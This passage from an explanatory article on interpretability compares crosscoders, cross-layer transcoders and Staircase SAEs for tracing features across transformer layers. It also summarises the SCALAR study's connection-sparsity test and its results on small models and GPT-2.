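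A *crosscoder* allows the direction to change. It reads the stream at all the layers it covers, computes one list of activations, and rebuilds each layer with a separate decoder:

$$z = \sigma\Big(\sum_\ell W_{\mathrm{enc}}^{\ell}\,h_\ell + b\Big), \qquad \hat{h}_\ell = W_{\mathrm{dec}}^{\ell}\,z + b_\ell$$

The two fear features, 4/0 and 5/2, would become a single feature with one decoder direction for layer 4 and another for layer 5. The feature is absent from any layer where its decoder direction is nearly zero.

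A crosscoder gives each feature one activation shared across layers instead of a separate activation at each layer. Suppose a model represents fear at layer 1 for the word "panic" but only at layer 6 for "my hands were shaking", after attention has combined the words. One crosscoder feature can't represent both starting points, because its decoder directions are the same for every token. In a crosscoder that reads all layers at once, later layers also help determine the activation, so an analyst can't treat that activation as a step in the model's computation.

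A *cross-layer transcoder* follows the direction of the computation, with each feature reading the residual stream at one layer and helping to imitate the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later ones. A feature computed at layer 4 can therefore contribute to the outputs at layers 5 to 11 without being learned again. This takes many decoder weights, because a 12-layer model has 78 pairs of a reading layer and a writing layer, compared with 12 for ordinary transcoders. The features also describe only what the MLPs do, so attention needs a separate analysis. The transcoder may also learn shortcuts, such as producing a result directly from the first layer when the model computes it in three steps.

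Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) argue in *SCALAR* for keeping dictionaries separate in general, because shared ones make it harder to see what any one layer represents. Apart from reconstruction error, the SAEs at two neighbouring layers describe everything in the stream at those points, so any effect of one layer's features on the next must pass through the block between them.

Their alternative, the *Staircase SAE*, is a compromise in which the layers share one dictionary but each layer can use more of it than the last. The first layer has $n$ features, the second has those and $n$ more, the third has $3n$, and so on. A feature has the same encoder and decoder weights in every layer where it appears, so one that persists across layers can keep its number. Each layer has its own biases, which allow it to switch off features it doesn't need.

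In a small test model, 55–75% of the features active at a given layer came from earlier parts of the dictionary. Fillingham and colleagues consider this compatible with the pass-through features found by co-activation. However, the design encourages reuse and the figure counts active features instead of dictionary entries, so it isn't an independent estimate of how many features persist.

In a variation on the design, training prevented later layers from adjusting the features they inherited, and those layers almost stopped using them. Features learned for one layer alone were apparently not good enough for the next, at least in this small model. Reuse depended on finding compromise features that suited several layers. This suggests that some near-matches between separate SAEs may also reflect small but useful adjustments to each layer.

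### What SCALAR measured

SCALAR, published in November 2025, is a test of how many connections an analyst needs to describe the effect of one layer's features on another's. Splitting, absorption and missing features can all add connections that reflect the SAEs more than the model. The test has four steps:

1. Estimate from gradients how strongly each upstream feature affects each downstream one.
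2. Keep only the strongest connections, and compute each downstream feature from the upstream features still connected to it.
3. Measure how much the model's predictions differ from those of the unmodified model.
4. Repeat this for different numbers of connections, plot the difference against the number kept, and take the area under the curve.

A small area means a few connections reproduce most of the model's behaviour. The area is the absolute score, and the relative score divides it by the number of possible connections between the two dictionaries. Both scores also depend on how well the SAEs reconstruct the stream, since poor reconstruction changes the predictions even with every connection in place.

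Most of the experiments used a four-layer model with 216,000 parameters, trained on Shakespeare. Across whole transformer blocks, the two scores led to opposite conclusions about Staircase SAEs. This table compares them with separate TopK SAEs, and lower scores are better:

| Block | Change in absolute score | Possible connections, compared with TopK | Change in relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
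| 0 | −7% | 2 times as many | −53% |
| 1 | +65% | 6 times | −73% |
| 2 | +107% | 12 times | −83% |
| 3 | +126% | 20 times | −89% |
| All | +29% | | −63% |

The growing dictionaries explain the contradiction. At the last block, the Staircase SAEs' absolute score was more than twice as high, but dividing by 20 times as many possible connections made the relative score 89% lower. Fillingham and colleagues consider the relative score fairer because larger dictionaries allow more connections. But the absolute score matters more to someone reading the resulting graph, and by that measure the Staircase SAEs were worse at three of the four blocks.

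The Staircase SAEs did better on both measures, by 19% and 60%, across the feedforward part of each block (the MLP and the path around it). Jacobian SAEs, whose training penalises the effect of upstream features on downstream ones, also improved the score across the MLPs alone, by 9% overall, but they weren't practical for whole blocks.

In GPT-2 small, Staircase SAEs lowered the relative score by 39%, but the same doubt about the absolute number of connections remains. Sharing weights didn't seem to make individual features harder to understand. In a blind comparison of 1,000 features of each kind, people preferred the TopK feature 348 times and the Staircase feature 342 times, and had no preference in the rest.

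SCALAR compares dictionaries, but an analyst could use the same procedure to compare ways of linking their features. The analyst would hold the SAEs fixed and, in the first step, rank connections by co-activation or decoder cosine instead of gradients. The better method would preserve the model's predictions with fewer connections. This test would not rely on automatic captions, and it would provide the direct comparison that the optimal-transport study lacks.

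The approaches differ in what they need from the analyst and in which kinds of relationship they can detect:

| Approach | Needs | Finds | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-activation | Two SAEs and millions of tokens | Features that fire on the same tokens, including splits and mergers | Links between tokens, very rare features |
| Decoder cosine | Two SAEs that describe the same space | Directions that the stream carries forward | Rotated directions, and most of the causal links that Droste and colleagues found in Pythia-160M |
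| SAE Match | The same, with dictionaries of equal size | One partner for every feature | Splits, mergers and features with no counterpart |
| Cosine matching to attention and MLP outputs | SAEs for the stream and for both outputs | Whether the stream or the block is the likely source of a feature | Origins that involve several features or a change of direction |
| Optimal transport | Two SAEs, text and the model's states on it | Features with similar contexts, even in distant layers or MLP outputs | Differences between similar words, and between broad and narrow features |
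| Multi-layer SAE | Training a new SAE on all layers | Features that keep the same direction | Features whose direction changes |
| Crosscoder | Training on several layers together | Features that persist while their direction changes | The layer at which a feature appears on a particular token |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Training on all MLPs together, with many decoder weights | Lasting effects of features that MLPs compute | What attention computes, and intermediate steps |
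| Staircase SAE | Training a growing dictionary with shared weights | Features that later layers can reuse | Features whose direction changes |
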